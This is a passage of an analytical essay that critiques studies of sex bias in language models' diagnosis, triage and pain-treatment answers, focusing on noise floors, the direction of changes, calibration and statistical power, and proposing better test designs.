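At a temperature of 0.5, the male and female lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% of the vignettes for DeepSeek and Gemini, 66% for Claude and 78% for gpt-4o-mini. A pair counted as different even if only the fifth diagnosis changed. The published overlap scores imply that lists that differed typically still shared three or four of their five diagnoses.

More importantly, the study's methods and results include no comparison between two lists for the same sex, so nobody can tell how many of the differences between male and female lists are related to sex. Suppose that in every vignette two diagnoses are practically tied for fifth place, so that chance decides which one makes the final list. A model that ignored sex would then produce mismatched lists in half the vignettes. With two such ties per vignette, it would do so in three quarters of them.

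Real lists won't be that evenly balanced, and taking the median of ten runs removes some of the noise, but plenty seems to remain. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, the overlap between gpt-4o-mini's male and female lists dropped from 0.76 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 means the same diagnoses. The patients were the same at both settings, so the extra disagreement must come mainly from randomness in how the model picks words. Overlap was still only 0.73 to 0.78 at the lowest temperature, which is consistent with a real effect of sex but doesn't prove one.

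The existing outputs would be enough to settle this. For each vignette, a researcher could pool the ten male and ten female lists, split them at random into two groups of ten, and summarise each group as before. If the random groups disagreed in 55% of vignettes, chance could explain nearly all of DeepSeek's 58%, whereas a figure of 15% would mean that the patient's sex accounted for most of the disagreement.

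In the same study, when Tsintsiper and colleagues let the models decline to guess a patient's sex, gpt-4o-mini declined every time, although it had chosen "female" in 70% of cases when forced to guess. Claude declined in 84% of cases, Gemini in 80% and DeepSeek in 58%. The forced guesses reveal associations between specialties and sexes, but a hospital system that has the patient's sex on record would not need to guess it.

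*EQUITRIAGE*, published in May 2026, counted changed answers on a much larger scale. It tests triage, so the models rate how urgently each emergency patient needs care, from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent), instead of giving a diagnosis. The vignettes come from emergency visits to the same Boston hospital that supplied CLIMB's cases. Of the 18,714 vignettes, 9,346 are real cases with an invented first name, and another 9,346 are copies of those cases with the sex and name changed. The other 22 describe sex-linked complaints and have no swapped copy.

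Three of the five models have open weights: DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral-Small-3.2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super. The urgency level changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of swaps. The researchers had decided in advance to attribute a rate of at most 5% to chance, and all five models exceeded it.

However, they measured the actual noise floor for only one model, Gemini-3-Flash, by running 499 vignettes twice. Two answers (0.4%) changed. Noise in the other four models can be roughly estimated from a "blind" version of the test, in which the researchers removed the patient's name, age and sex and replaced the remaining gendered pronouns with "they". Nothing else distinguished the two vignettes in a pair, so they should then be identical, and any changed answer should be noise.

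| Model | Answers changed by the sex swap | Answers changed in the blind version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

The sex swap changed many more answers than the blind version did for the two closed models, but about the same number or fewer for all three open-weight models. The study treats the blind version as a way to remove bias and reports that it failed to reduce the number of changes for the open-weight models. A simpler reading is that these models' answers were already unstable, even at a temperature of 0. The blind rate is only a rough estimate of this instability, since removing a patient's age could leave more cases on the border between two levels. Still, it would be a mistake to treat Nemotron's 43.8% as a measure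 of sex bias.

In a smaller study, *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions, and added an opening phrase that stated an age, race and sex. They report that 20.3% of answers changed, although their figures for the individual models average 36%. They too report no noise floor, even though they ran each original question ten times and could have measured one. A changed answer is also hardly evidence about sex bias when the added phrase contradicts the question, as in one where a 45-year-old white man "presents with" a 25-year-old woman who has double vision.

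### The direction of the changes

Noise should push answers in both directions equally often, so an imbalance between the directions is better evidence of sex bias than a high total of changed answers. *EQUITRIAGE* reports the ratio of swaps in which the woman's version got the less urgent level to swaps in which the man's did. Combining that ratio with the total gives the first two columns of this table.

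| Model | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Group gap (points) | Calibration gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.2% | 3.8% | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.7% | 5.0% | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 5.2% | 4.7% | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 6.1% | 6.6% | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 21.0% | 22.8% | 0.7 | 2.0 |

DeepSeek has the clearest sex effect, although its total number of changes is no higher than its rough noise floor. It rated the woman as less urgent in 8.2% of pairs and the man in 3.8%, a difference of about 4.4 percentage points. In the blind version, the two directions were equally common. Noise alone would not produce a ratio above 2 to 1 over thousands of pairs.

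Mistral's changes are close to balanced, and the small difference could be chance. Nemotron's changes lean slightly the other way. Its main problem is that its urgency ratings are inconsistent, which is dangerous for patients of either sex.

The last two columns show other measures of fairness. The group gap is the difference between the share of women and the share of men that a model puts in the two most urgent levels. It can be tiny even when many individual ratings change with the patient's sex. If 20 of 100 patients are rated more urgent as women and another 20 more urgent as men, the swap changes 40 ratings, but the totals for women and men can still match. Nemotron's results are close to this pattern. All five models, including DeepSeek, stay within the study's 5-point limit for the group gap.

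The calibration gap compares hospital admission rates for women and men with the same urgency rating. *EQUITRIAGE* concludes from DeepSeek's low gap that an audit of calibration alone would miss the model's lean against women. That conclusion is sound, but the good calibration scores may mean even less than the study suggests. *EQUITRIAGE* matched each vignette with the real patient's outcome. If it did so for the sex-swapped copies too, the "women" and "men" are the same patients with the same outcomes, and a model that gives both versions the same rating in 88% of pairs will have nearly equal admission rates almost automatically. A calibration test that used only the original records would be more informative.

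DeepSeek's disparity is largest for chest pain, where it rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10. But chest pain is a poor test of the zero target, because heart attacks are more common in men and doctors overlook them more often in women. The researchers could learn more by checking the admission rate among the real women whom DeepSeek rated as less urgent than their male copies. If those women were as sick as the men rated one level more urgent, DeepSeek's lower ratings would be hard to defend.

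### How strong are the findings of no bias?

Two other studies found no significant effect of sex. In *Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral*, Ahmed and Sadka tested the 7-billion-parameter Mistral Instruct model on MedQA questions. The model answered 42.7% of the 1,272 original questions correctly and 40.2% of the 1,129 versions with the patient's sex changed. The difference was not significant (p = 0.219), but the study could reliably detect only differences of about 5.7 points or more.

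A more basic weakness of the design is that its result combines swaps from men to women with swaps from women to men. Suppose a model gets 45% of questions right when the patient is a man and 39% when the patient is a woman, and half the original questions are about each. Its accuracy is 42% on the originals and still 42% after every patient's sex is swapped, because half the questions are still about each sex. Comparing these totals could therefore miss a considerable bias against women. Analyzing the two directions separately would fix this without new model runs.

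Ahmed and Sadka also looked separately at questions that the model had first answered correctly. When the patient's sex was changed, the model still answered about 294 of 296 correctly, and none of its originally wrong answers became correct. This would make its answers very stable, but the analysis counts only 330 of the original questions as correct, compared with 543 in the main one, so the two sets of figures are inconsistent. They may come from different temperature settings, since the study used both 0 and 0.7.

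The pain study by Young and Matthews, who also wrote *EQUITRIAGE*, is much stronger evidence. They collected responses in November 2026 from 17 models, some released that autumn. They presented each case with eight patients, a man and a woman from each of four racial groups, and compared the other seven with the White man.

The larger of the study's two parts included 1,386 such comparisons. Twenty-five had a p-value below 0.05, but none remained significant after the study-wide correction. Six remained significant after a narrower correction within a single model. In all six, a Black patient received a higher pain rating or more opioids than the White man. The differences in pain ratings between women and men had no consistent direction.

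Young and Matthews also ran the same prompts with different random seeds to measure how often each model's answers changed by chance. Changing the patient's identity as well as the seed raised the rate of changed answers by a median of only half a percentage point. High-dose rates ranged from 6% to 93% across models, so at least in these cases, a patient's treatment would depend far more on which model the hospital had installed than on the patient's sex.

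The study detected no difference in pain ratings. It also showed that any difference must be small, which is stronger evidence than failing to find one. On the 50 clinician-written cases, every difference was reliably within about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The limits on differences in opioid decisions are looser. Of 238 differences in how often a model offered an opioid, 229 were reliably within ten percentage points, but only 170 were within five. In one emergency department study that Young and Matthews cite, 56% of men and 45% of women received an opioid, a gap of 11 points. Most of the model results rule out a gap that large, but many can't rule out a gap half that size.

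### Why do the answers differ?

The same two people ran *EQUITRIAGE* and the pain study, and the results are compatible even though they seem to disagree. The apparent disagreement is partly due to sample size. *EQUITRIAGE* had 9,346 pairs, enough to detect DeepSeek's net lean of about 4.4 points in triage. The pain study had 50 cases, so it could easily have missed a lean of that size in opioid decisions.

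The tasks also differ in how much a patient's sex can affect the answer. On the clinician-written pain cases, differences between the cases explained 79% to 99% of the variation in a model's ratings, so patients with the same case mostly got the same rating. Opioid offers were often just as fixed, with 9 of the 17 configurations offering one to the White man at least 95% of the time. A short triage vignette with a complaint, a few vital signs and a list of medicines more often falls between two triage levels, where a small influence can change the answer.

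Sex is also medically relevant to some tasks. It affects the likely causes of chest pain, for example, but has no obvious bearing on how much a broken thigh bone hurts. CLIMB's "sex-neutral" cases include both kinds, so some of the recall that models lost on women could reflect a reasonable use of disease rates, especially since every patient in the test was originally a man with a man's diagnoses.

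The disparity also depends on how the prompt signals the patient's sex. Most task tests state it, while CLIMB's association test uses only first names. *EQUITRIAGE* separated the two cues for DeepSeek. When only the stated sex and pronouns changed, DeepSeek rated the woman's version less urgent 1.57 times as often as the man's. Swapping a name for another of the same sex had no directional effect (a ratio of 1.02). Changing both the sex and the name raised the ratio to 2.15. An unusual name therefore doesn't explain DeepSeek's disparity, but a name that fits the stated sex appears to strengthen it.

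In the pain study, the six differences that remained significant after the narrower correction all came from prompts that stated race and sex. Young and Matthews suggest that safety training may have taught models to take extra care when a prompt mentions a protected group, though they didn't test this. If they are right, a model could treat the same patient differently depending on whether the prompt states her sex or only implies it through her name. An association test based on names would then predict the model's behaviour only when the prompt implies sex through a name.

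### Linking the two tests disease by disease

Comparing nine models is a weak way to find out whether associations affect diagnoses, and comparing many diseases within one model would be better. For example, researchers could test whether a model that links gout with men and thyroid disease with women also suggests gout more readily for a man, and thyroid disease more readily for a woman, when the findings are the same.

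With an open-weight model, a tester could answer this by comparing probabilities instead of counting changed answers. For each disease, the tester would write a case with inconclusive findings, make a male and a female version, and read the probability that the model gives to the disease in each. The tester could then compare the signed difference between the two probabilities with the signed association for that disease after removing the model's general preference for one sex's names.

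Calculating the correlation across diseases instead of models would make it much more precise. If there is no true relationship, a correlation across nine models varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.35, so all but very strong relationships are easy to miss. With 400 diseases, the standard deviation falls to about 0.05, although closely related diseases would add less information than unrelated ones. There should be good evidence that each disease occurs at equal rates in women and men, because otherwise the correlation would reflect shared medical knowledge as well as any shared bias.
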